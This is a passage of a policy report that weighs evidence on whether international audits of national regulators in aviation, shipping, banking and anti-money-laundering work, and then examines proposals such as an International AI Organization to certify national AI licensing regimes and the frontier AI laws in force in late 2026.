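These two studies are the best evidence that compliance is more than a sign of wealth. But a country with a competent and honest civil service will probably have a good aviation authority, good air traffic control and good rescue services, and a regression that controls for GDP does not separate their effects.

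Missing data are another problem. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, confirm that developing countries have much poorer safety records. They add that nobody can calculate reliable fatality rates for many airlines with fatal accidents, because figures on how much these airlines fly are not available. These airlines are probably concentrated in countries with weak regulators, where the data would be most useful for studying audits.

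Accident rates also vary a lot by chance in places with few flights. The table uses ICAO's figures for scheduled flights in 2010. The last column shows how much one more accident would have raised each region's rate.

| Region | Flights (millions) | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Accidents per million flights | Effect of one more accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.0 | 17 | 3 | 16.8 | +1.0 |
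| Asia | 7.6 | 24 | 9 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Europe | 7.3 | 24 | 2 | 3.3 | +0.1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.0 | 16 | 5 | 5.4 | +0.3 |
| North America | 10.6 | 35 | 0 | 3.3 | +0.1 |
| Oceania | 1.1 | 5 | 0 | 4.8 | +1.0 |

Africa's accident rate was so high that chance is unlikely to explain it. Oceania's rate was above the world average of 4.0, but two fewer accidents would have put it well below that.

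Crashes have since become even rarer. According to ICAO, scheduled airliners had four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten the year before. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people. A comparison of audit scores with deaths in 2025 would mostly reflect where that one crash happened.

Suppose that airlines in Northland, the invented country with too few inspectors, make 100,000 flights a year. IATA (2026) puts the recent world rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, Northland would have one every 56 years on average. If poor oversight made its flights five times as dangerous, it would have one about every 11 years, but would still have a 41% chance of having none in a decade. Ten years without a fatal accident is therefore weak evidence of how good a small country's regulator is. This is a good reason to audit regulators directly, but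 it also makes it hard to check a single country's audit results against its accident record.

Deficient state oversight contributed to 33% of commercial accidents over a five-year period, according to IATA data that Flight Safety Foundation cites. This suggests how bad regulation could lead to crashes, but the figure needs to be compared with the share of all flights that take place under equally deficient regulators. If that share is also a third, accidents are no more common under those regulators than elsewhere. Investigators also look for oversight failures after a crash, and could probably find some behind many flights that landed safely.

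### ICAO's chart of accidents that did not happen

ICAO marked the programme's 25th anniversary with a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the actual number, which falls. The other is a projection:

projected accidents = lowest accident rate in 1975–1999 × flights in that year

The projected number of fatal accidents rises because traffic has grown, while the actual number falls, and a wide gap opens between them after 1999, when the audits began. For example, if the lowest rate had been one fatal accident per million flights, the projection for a year with 40 million flights would be 40 fatal accidents. If ten actually happened, the gap would be 30.

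ICAO used the lowest earlier rate instead of the average, which made the gap smaller. But it still assumed that without audits, flying would never have become safer than in the best year before 2000. Accident rates had been falling for decades, even though the number of accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s as traffic grew. If the rate in the example had kept falling by 4% a year for 25 years, the projection would be about 14 accidents, and the gap would shrink from 30 to 4.

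Any remaining gap would have many causes. ICAO itself credits technology and other oversight measures as well as its audits. Oster and colleagues report that devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground have almost eliminated one type of crash on the aircraft that carry them, that engines fail less often, and that pilots train in better simulators. Weather forecasts have also improved, and investigators have learned from earlier accidents. These changes could account for the whole improvement, so the chart can't show whether audits contributed to it.

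ICAO's first audits reached different states in different years, so a stronger test would be whether accidents fell sooner in the states it audited first. Accidents may be too rare for even this test to give a clear answer.

### Shipping has outcomes but few public results

Inspectors detain ships far more often than airliners crash, so a flag state's detention rate depends less on luck than a country's crash rate does. Detention figures are also public, but researchers cannot match them to audit results because IMO's audit summaries are anonymous and states can withhold their full reports.

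A study of only the states that publish their audit results would be unreliable. Governments with good results have more reason to publish, so the sample might include very few bad results, which could hide a real relationship between audit results and detentions. Casualties are also hard to attribute to the flag state, because a ship may also sink because of its owner, its crew or the weather.

IMO holds all the audit reports and could do the study without breaking confidentiality by publishing only the overall correlation between audit results and detentions. It would need to use only the results for flag-state duties, since a state's other duties don't affect whether its ships are detained abroad.

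### The same portfolio at different banks

The Basel Committee's grades are hard to test against bank failures because most countries have the top grade and serious banking crises are rare. Credit Suisse's failure shows that good rules are not enough. The committee had rated Switzerland compliant on capital in 2013, and the bank reported capital well above the minimum at the end of 2022, but it lost its depositors' confidence and had to be rescued in March 2023.

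In its two 2013 reports on risk weights, the Committee examined the more useful question of whether banks under similar rules report similar ratios for similar risks. Real banks own different assets, so differences in their ratios may be justified. The Committee therefore gave large banks the same imaginary assets and asked each to calculate the capital requirement with its own models, as it would for real ones. Any difference then had to come from the models, the national rules or the supervisors.

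For credit risk, 32 banks rated the same borrowers. They largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk, but disagreed on how risky they were. The Committee calculated how a reported capital ratio of 10% would change if each bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks and about two points in either direction for the most extreme, so a reported 10% could have meant 8% at one bank and 12% at another.

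The spread was wider for market risk. On one diversified portfolio of traded assets, the lowest capital requirement was €13.4 million and the highest €34.2 million, about two and a half times as much. Part of the difference arose because supervisors had made some banks multiply their models' results by a larger number than other banks had to use.

A two-point difference is larger than the 1.3 points that Northland's biggest bank gained from a lenient clause on business loans. An assessor would probably call that clause material. The same assessor, checking only the text of the rules, would find nothing wrong in a country whose supervisor had approved an equally lenient model. The exercises show that a compliant grade does not guarantee that banks' ratios are comparable, a problem that the output floor in the final Basel III rules is partly meant to address. The assessments may still be useful,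 since the spread might be even wider if the rules differed too.

### Measuring money that criminals hide

The FATF rates results in practice, but its critics say that most of these results are activities, such as inspections, investigations and confiscations, and that none of them measures how much money criminals launder.

Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter made a broad version of this criticism in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a study of how international bodies evaluate national controls. They found that no international organisation had made a substantial effort to assess the costs or benefits of these controls. Much of their evidence predates the FATF's separate ratings for effectiveness, so it does not settle whether those ratings are any good.

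Ronald Pol took up that question in his 2020 article *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* He estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion a year from some $3 trillion of criminal proceeds, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. On these figures, the recovery rate is:

3 billion ÷ 3,000 billion = 0.1%

The total for criminal proceeds is a rough guess, but even if the true figure were a third as large, the recovery rate would be only 0.3%.

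Recovered money is an incomplete measure of success, however. If a drug gang gives up a business because it cannot bank the profits, the controls have worked even though no one confiscates anything. A rise in confiscations is also ambiguous. If Northland's police seize $40 million this year, up from $20 million last year, they may have become better at finding criminal money, or there may be twice as much of it.

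The FATF has a reasonable case for using activities as evidence. Launderers hide what they do, so a rating based on the amount of laundering would rest on guesswork, whereas assessors can check whether police trace the money in serious cases. But a good rating does not prove that crime has fallen. Nobody has shown that countries with high effectiveness ratings have less laundering, and it is hard to see how anyone could with current data.

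### Pakistan's pilot examinations

Individual failures can reveal weaknesses in an audit that don't show up in correlations. In June 2020 Pakistan grounded 262 airline pilots suspected of cheating in their licence exams, according to *ICAO withdraws safety objection after Pakistan pilot scandal* (Hassan, 2022). European and American regulators barred the national carrier, Pakistan International Airlines.

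In a paper to ICAO, Pakistan wrote that anomalies in the examinations had come to light in 2018, and that it was already correcting them when ICAO declared a significant safety concern (SSC). The SSC covered examinations held by the aviation authority and by training organisations to which it had delegated the task. The newspaper Dawn dates the resulting restrictions to 18 September 2020.

Pakistan's overall score gave no indication of cheating in its pilot examinations. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan achieves 75% aviation safety score* (2021) reported that ICAO's report for 2020 listed the country among 46 that had implemented more than 75% of safety standards. The audit covered examinations, since ICAO had audited pilot licensing from the start. But an examination file can look perfect even if someone else sat the paper for the candidate. To discover this, an auditor would have to observe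 examinations, check records of where candidates were that day, or test some of the pilots again.

Retesting would not need many pilots. If three in ten of Northland's pilots had cheated, a random sample of ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. However, a pilot who had cheated might now have enough experience to pass.

ICAO audited Pakistan from 29 November to 10 December 2021 and withdrew the SSC soon afterwards. Pakistan's paper gives the new score as 72.3%, but *PCAA achieves major progress in ICAO safety standards compliance* (Uddin, 2024) gives 70.39% for 2021 and 84.41% after a validation mission in June 2024. The EU's aviation regulator called the withdrawal an important step but refused to lift its own ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*. ICAO's approval was not enough evidence for the regulator to trust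 Pakistani licences, and the EU did not let the airline return until November 2024.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 but had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

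Delegation is legal and common, because a regulator rarely has enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. But the regulator may no longer understand what its delegates approve. A review by American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

ICAO expects states to supervise the people they designate to carry out oversight for them, and it asks states that build aircraft about design and manufacturing. But its last full audit of the United States before the 737 MAX crashes was in 2007. The country had scored far above the world average, and the delegation arrangement that Boeing used for the MAX did not begin until 2009.

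A more recent audit might also have missed the problem. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has a working system for certifying aircraft. They do not repeat the engineering analysis of a particular model. Specialists who studied this certification after the crashes came to different conclusions. Flight Safety Foundation reported that another panel called the FAA's certification process "effective", though it urged further safety measures. A general audit team with two weeks to cover eight subjects would have been unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion before the crashes.

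The failure also affected dozens of other countries, whose airlines flew the MAX mostly because their own regulators had accepted the FAA's certificate with limited checks. The score of a country that designs aircraft for the whole world matters more to foreign passengers than most countries' scores do, but ICAO calculates them all the same way.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

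Basel's liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The United States applied the full requirement only to its largest banks and some others with particular risks. Silicon Valley Bank had over $200 billion in assets but was exempt under changes that American regulators made in 2019. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, later estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

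The Basel Committee gave the American liquidity rules a good grade in 2017, and the failure does not show that the grade was wrong. The Committee assesses rules against standards for internationally active banks, so a country may exempt a large domestic bank without deviating from them. The 2019 changes also came after the assessment.

Supervision was a separate weakness. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials had therefore seen many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time. An aviation audit would cover this under the resolution of safety issues, but the Basel assessments do not cover supervision.

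It is uncertain whether the full liquidity rule would have saved the bank. The rule assumes that withdrawals are spread over a month, but the bank's came in a day. Even so, the bank would have had to correct or report the shortfall, which would at least have given supervisors an earlier reason to act.

### Scope, paper evidence, averages and age

Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest example of an audit whose scope was too narrow to catch the danger. The assessors did what they were asked to do, but the audit didn't cover the bank that failed. An audit can fix this only by covering more institutions or more of the regulator's work, and readers need to know what it covered before they are reassured by its grade.

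In Pakistan the audit covered the right area, but auditors could not detect the fraud from documents. Auditors are most likely to be misled by documents when the officials who do the work also keep the records of it. ICAO's newer questions about how well a process works help only if the auditors observe the process or test its results themselves.

Averaging hides a serious failure among many satisfactory answers. Suppose five of Northland's 700 applicable questions concern pilot examinations, and it fails all five because anyone can buy a pass. Its score falls by only 0.7 points, although none of its pilots' licences can be trusted. The SSC procedure is meant for such cases, but someone has to discover the failure first. Basel grades and FATF ratings are less prone to this problem because they are not averages.

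The American aviation audit was out of date by the time it mattered. Old scores are also a problem for studies of audits, because a researcher who compares a ten-year-old score with this year's accidents may find no relationship even if the score was accurate when ICAO gave it.

Correcting one of these errors can make another worse. If ICAO's teams stayed twice as long to watch examinations and retest pilots, the same number of auditors would complete about six full audits a year instead of twelve. Auditing every member once would then take 32 years instead of 16. Direct tests are therefore most useful for the few functions where a hidden failure would be dangerous and the records are easy to fake.

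## Who has proposed such audits for AI, and how would they work?

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose applying the approach of ICAO, IMO and the FATF to AI. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries whose AI regulation meets an international minimum standard. The IAIO would examine governments, and each government would supervise its own developers.

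The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military ones. Trager and colleagues limit it this way mainly because private companies build most of the leading models, some international regulation of civilian AI already appears feasible, and arms control is slow and often fails. But if a government moved a dangerous project from a company to its defence ministry, the auditors would no longer have any right to ask about it.

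### Three licences

The IAIO would write its standards together with national regulators, and each country could choose its own legal means of meeting them. Trager and colleagues sketch one version, in which every country requires three kinds of licence. They measure a model's size by the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
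|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Over 10²⁴ operations in training | Describe the training, data and hardware in advance, and have the risks evaluated |
| Developers | A set amount of computing power (no figure given) | Keep systems secure, follow guidance on sharing models and document past compliance |
| Data centres and their operators | Over 1,000 data-centre chips | Refuse unlicensed developers and projects, account for chips bought and report frontier training |

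The licences support each other. A developer that wanted to train a large model without permission would still need a data centre, and the operator could lose its own licence by helping.

States would have to agree on the thresholds. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found suggested thresholds for training compute ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

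### Certifying a country

To certify a country, the IAIO would check that its law contains the standards and that its regulator can reliably enforce them, so a country with good laws but no inspectors should fail. Trager and colleagues expect the check to include a test of results, similar to the FATF's assessment of 11 outcomes.

The IAIO would offer to monitor companies in countries that cannot afford an expert regulator, and those countries would impose any penalties. Small aviation authorities already share staff in a similar way. But the IAIO would then be certifying some countries based partly on its own work, which would give it a reason not to look hard for faults.

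A certificate also gives less detail than the results of most existing audits. ICAO publishes a percentage and lets other governments draw their own conclusions, while a country either has an IAIO certificate or does not. The FAA's system is more similar, since it places foreign aviation regulators in one of two categories. Because so much would depend on one decision, governments would have good reason to lobby the IAIO before it decided.

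Trager and colleagues cite the record of existing schemes as a sign that their own is feasible. They note that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, and that compliance with the FATF's Recommendations rose in the years up to 2022. Neither trend is strong evidence that audits work, since flying became safer for many reasons and the FATF figures cover laws rather than results.

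### Trade bans

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, but participating states would restrict trade with countries that lacked its certificate. They would ban imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to it. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow such measures where safety or essential security requires them, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

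The export controls look more practical than the import bans. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. By contrast, a customs officer who inspects a car can't see which AI model helped to design it, and a company can use a foreign model over the internet without importing anything. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods.

They also suggest a stricter version, in which a country must apply the bans itself to be certified. This is meant to solve a free-rider problem. Punishing another country costs money and damages goodwill, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others.

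Suppose Northland, the invented country from earlier sections, can earn $6 billion a year from AI trade with certified countries and $2 billion from trade with uncertified ones. If bans on trade with uncertified countries were voluntary, Northland could get a certificate, ignore the bans and earn all $8 billion. Other governments could do the same, and soon nobody would enforce the bans. If certification requires the bans, Northland can't earn both amounts, so it enforces them and keeps the $6 billion. States that wanted to stop enforcing the bans would have to change the international rules together.

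The same figures show how the system could collapse. Suppose a large country that accounts for $5 billion of Northland's certified trade leaves. Northland's trade with certified countries falls to $1 billion, and its trade with uncertified ones rises to $7 billion. Northland would then do better to leave too, which would make the certificate less valuable to the countries that remained. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets, or even one, could start such a cascade. They think the system would then, at best, fall back to voluntary bans. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start.

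A notice period would delay a country's departure and give the other members time to prepare or negotiate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A notice period would not change Northland's calculation if the large country left anyway.

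The existing schemes offer little direct precedent for the stricter rule. ICAO informs other governments of a significant safety concern and lets them decide what to do. The FATF comes closer when it asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but neither is a major market. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked in some areas of shipping. They also cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may have agreed to such enforcement mainly where they already wanted the treaty to work, so the finding is weaker support for a treaty that major powers resist.

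### Other proposals

Ho and colleagues, including Trager, had published a broader survey a month earlier. They describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and might monitor compliance, but they do not choose between auditing regulators and inspecting data centres. They also mention trade restrictions, and access to AI technology or computing power as a reward for joining. A main worry is that international standards take a long time to write while AI changes quickly. For urgent risks, they suggest that a small group of leading or allied states might have to start alone. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, likewise think that a few major states could start and let trade pressure bring in the rest.

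A different model comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The agency would first compare companies' published policies with the rules, then monitor chips remotely, and only later try inspections. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest data centres, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. If an operator had tampered with 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip.

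Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country could not easily stockpile chips in advance, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield sees the difference between this agency and the IAIO as one of degree, since the agency would also help harmonise national rules.

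Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which national AI safety institutes test every model above a threshold. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start to require a licence. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more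 than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on this draft and discusses how inspectors from an international authority could check compliance with a ban on dangerous research.

| Proposal | What outsiders check | Who checks | Main pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National laws and regulators | An international certifier | Trade bans |
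| Belfield | Developers and data centres | An international agency | Access to chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models, developers and the supply of computing power | National institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | Enforcement by each state, with trade and shared benefits as incentives |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training and research | A coalition's inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects |

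Two proposals borrow the structure of existing regulation more than its audits. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends one framework agreement with annexes, like the Chicago Convention, and a common method for evaluating frontier models. National rules would remain separate but compatible. ICT4Peace (2026) models its proposal on the bank reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. It would make rules binding only for extreme risks from the most powerful systems, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and leave everything else to national governments. It also argues that few countries will accept binding rules unless they get access to the technology. This matters for an audit system because most countries have no frontier developer to license and would mainly be agreeing to restrict their own purchases.

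Official bodies have not gone as far. According to Belfield, the UN Secretary-General was among those who called for an AI version of the IAEA in 2023, and a French national commission recommended a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. So far, the UN has set up a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to audit anyone. The General Assembly created it by resolution, and governments met under its name in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports.

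### Why audit regulators instead of developers?

The main argument for auditing regulators rather than companies is that it protects secrets. Suppose Northland's leading developer has discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. An international inspector who examined the training process might learn the method and take it to a rival country. Under the IAIO proposal, only Northland's own regulator would examine the process. Trager and colleagues describe national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. States with no secrets of their own could still invite the IAIO to monitor their companies.

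Auditing regulators also lets countries use different methods. One might create a new agency and another might rely on existing ministries, and both could pass if they achieved the required results. National regulators can also act faster than an international body, because they can order a company to stop under national law. The IAEA has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision.

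The firewall is incomplete, however, because writing good standards may itself require secret knowledge. If the new training method spread, developers could build a dangerous model well below the licensing threshold, and the IAIO would need to know about the method to set the threshold correctly. Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from governments, with confidentiality agreements, private briefings for the director and a few staff, and penalties for leaks. A state could also recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, but other states would then have less reason to accept it. Trager and colleagues expect that some governments would still hold back information.

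An audit that tests practice raises the same problem. Pakistan's pilot examinations showed that auditors can learn little from files written by the officials whose work they are checking. To judge whether Northland's regulator had examined a model properly, auditors would need to see some of the evidence the regulator had used, and a more thorough audit would bring them closer to the developer's secrets.

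### A regulator may shield its national champion

A government may see its best AI company as a source of wealth and military strength, so its regulator may be reluctant to restrict the company. The regulator may also depend on the company's expertise, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX. If Northland's regulator approved everything the company submitted and kept orderly records, the firewall that protects the company's secrets would also hide the regulator's leniency.

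The auditors could respond by putting the burden of proof on Northland, as the FATF does. Northland would have to show that its regulator had delayed, changed or refused some applications, and explain its decisions on the rest. Foreign regulators could also test the model once it was on sale and compare their results with Northland's. If they quickly found a dangerous capability that Northland had missed, that would count against its regulator, regardless of what was in its files. These tests would happen after release, so they couldn't prevent harm during training.

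Trager and colleagues would also let leading states assess foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does in aviation. A second assessment makes collusion harder to hide, but they warn that IAIO certification would be worth less if countries with large markets also required their own checks.

A strict government is still hard to audit if its criteria are secret. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An auditor cannot tell whether such a government blocks one model for safety and allows another as a favour, because there are no written rules to check the decisions against. The IAIO would have to insist on published criteria for its audits to be of much use.

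### Rival powers may not want the same thing

Nearly every government wants foreign aircraft to arrive safely and gains nothing when a rival's airliner crashes. In AI, a government may gain a military or economic advantage if only its rivals slow down. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers had more in common on aviation and nuclear energy than they do on AI. Some governments might also use the audits to spy on foreign companies.

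Trager and colleagues suggest keeping the great powers involved by reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also note that these powers share an interest in avoiding a global catastrophe and in preventing small states and private groups from gaining the means to threaten them.

If that is not enough, allied states could start without their rivals. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Allies would find it easier to share sensitive information, but the agency would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. If the agency's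 rules delayed its members by a year, they could lose their lead without making the most advanced models any safer.

Scher and colleagues offer a better answer for rivals that do want an agreement. Each side would verify the other's compliance to its own satisfaction, so neither would have to trust an international auditor. This would require far more access than auditing a regulator does, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

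### Models cross borders more easily than aircraft

Officials can refuse a foreign airline permission to land, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy, and people abroad may use it over the internet without any copy leaving its home country. If Northland's regulator lets a developer publish a dangerous model, withdrawing Northland's certificate will not recover the copies people have already downloaded. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it, so someone who steals one does not need a frontier data centre to use it.

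The best response is to apply the controls before the model can spread. Frontier training still needs many specialised chips, and the data centres that house them are large, expensive and hard to hide. A certified country would have to license the data centres, keep track of their chips and make developers protect their models from theft. An audit could check all three measures while the model was still in one place.

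This reply will weaken as training takes less computation. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²² in 2026. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to license more developers each time, and the auditors would have more countries to worry about. If ordinary computers eventually became powerful enough to train such models, control over data centres would no longer work.

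### One failure may be too costly to correct

Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from crashes, and ICAO audits states on the assumption that they can correct their faults over time. Thailand took 28 months to resolve its significant safety concern after the public warning. The most capable AI models take months to train, so a developer in a country with a weak regulator could produce several in that time. A corrective action plan would come too late if one of them caused a catastrophe.

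Licensing before training reduces this risk, and an audit could come before a country issued its first licence. The IAIO could also suspend a certificate at once if it found a dangerous gap. The other states would then stop exporting chips to that country while its regulator fixed the problem, although chips already there would keep working.

Scher and colleagues raise a deeper objection, arguing that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. They conclude that the world must stop before anyone trains such a system. If they are right, a competent regulator could follow every agreed procedure and still license a system that causes a disaster. An audit showing that the regulator applies its tests properly would not make up for tests that do not work. Scholefield and colleagues, who favour tests, quote the UK's AI institute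 as saying that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

A regulator can, however, refuse a licence when it does not know whether a model is safe, and auditors can check that it refuses in such cases. For the most powerful models, requiring this might amount to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, except that a developer could end it with convincing evidence that its model is safe.

### Combining audits with inspections

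Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. National institutes would test the models and accept each other's results, since an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. International inspectors could check the supply and use of chips, which would reveal less about how a model works than examining its training code would. A regulator audit would fit this scheme because states would have more reason to accept a foreign institute's results if outsiders had examined the institute.

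Suppose inspectors find that data centres in Northland performed 2 × 10²⁶ training operations in a year, but the models its regulator licensed account for only 1.5 × 10²⁶. The difference of 5 × 10²⁵ is 50 times the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. It might come from thousands of small experiments or from one large secret model. The auditors could ask the regulator to explain the difference, and would learn a good deal from whether the regulator had already noticed it.

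Some researchers work on both approaches. Trager, for example, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on auditing AI developers.

A combined scheme would require more from each government than audits alone. Northland might admit auditors to its regulator's offices but keep inspectors out of its data centres. The other states would then have to decide whether to certify it anyway.

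## What would an audit of an AI licensing regime check?

An auditor needs a licensing regime to examine and a standard to compare it with, and in late 2026 both are mostly missing. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires a developer to obtain a safety licence before it trains a frontier model. But several governments have introduced lighter duties, which show what material an auditor would have.

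### The rules in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the state does not approve the models.

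The idea behind California's SB 53, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is that companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check them, so violations would come to light through journalists, whistleblowers or the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

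New York's RAISE Act looks more like a licensing law, but it only requires developers to register. From 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether its models are safe. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

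Illinois will require a similar statement from the same date. From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. The FATF made much the same change when it began to rate effectiveness, although the Illinois auditors will examine companies rather than the state.

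The federal government's position is harder to describe. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that a June 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government assess a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the range of models it covers is unclear.

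The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but do not need permission to train or release them. China comes closest to requiring permission. Its 2023 rules require companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

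| Jurisdiction | Permission needed? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | No, but developers must register | Published framework, quarterly risk assessments, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | No, but developers must register | Incident reports within 72 hours; published framework and annual independent audits from 2028 |
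| US federal government | Not officially | Voluntary government testing before release |
| European Union | No | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |
| China | In practice, for many public services | Security assessment and filing |

A licensing law is under discussion in the United States. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the draft Ban Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for advanced AI work. The department would have full access to developers' data centres and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed.

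An international auditor would also have to decide whom to audit in the United States. Three states have the strongest written rules, while the federal government prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy. Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries, so good enforcement in California alone would not be enough.

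### No agreed standard

American state laws are the closest thing to a common text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two state laws. An auditor could use this shared template to check whether a state requires a framework and receives incident reports.

Under the template, each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so there is no set standard for how safe a model has to be. Suppose one company will not release a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than one of 1,000 attempts, and another accepts up to 100. Both can publish their frameworks, follow them and comply with the law. Shipping has a similar problem with requirements "to the satisfaction of the Administration", but there at least a government decides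 what is satisfactory.

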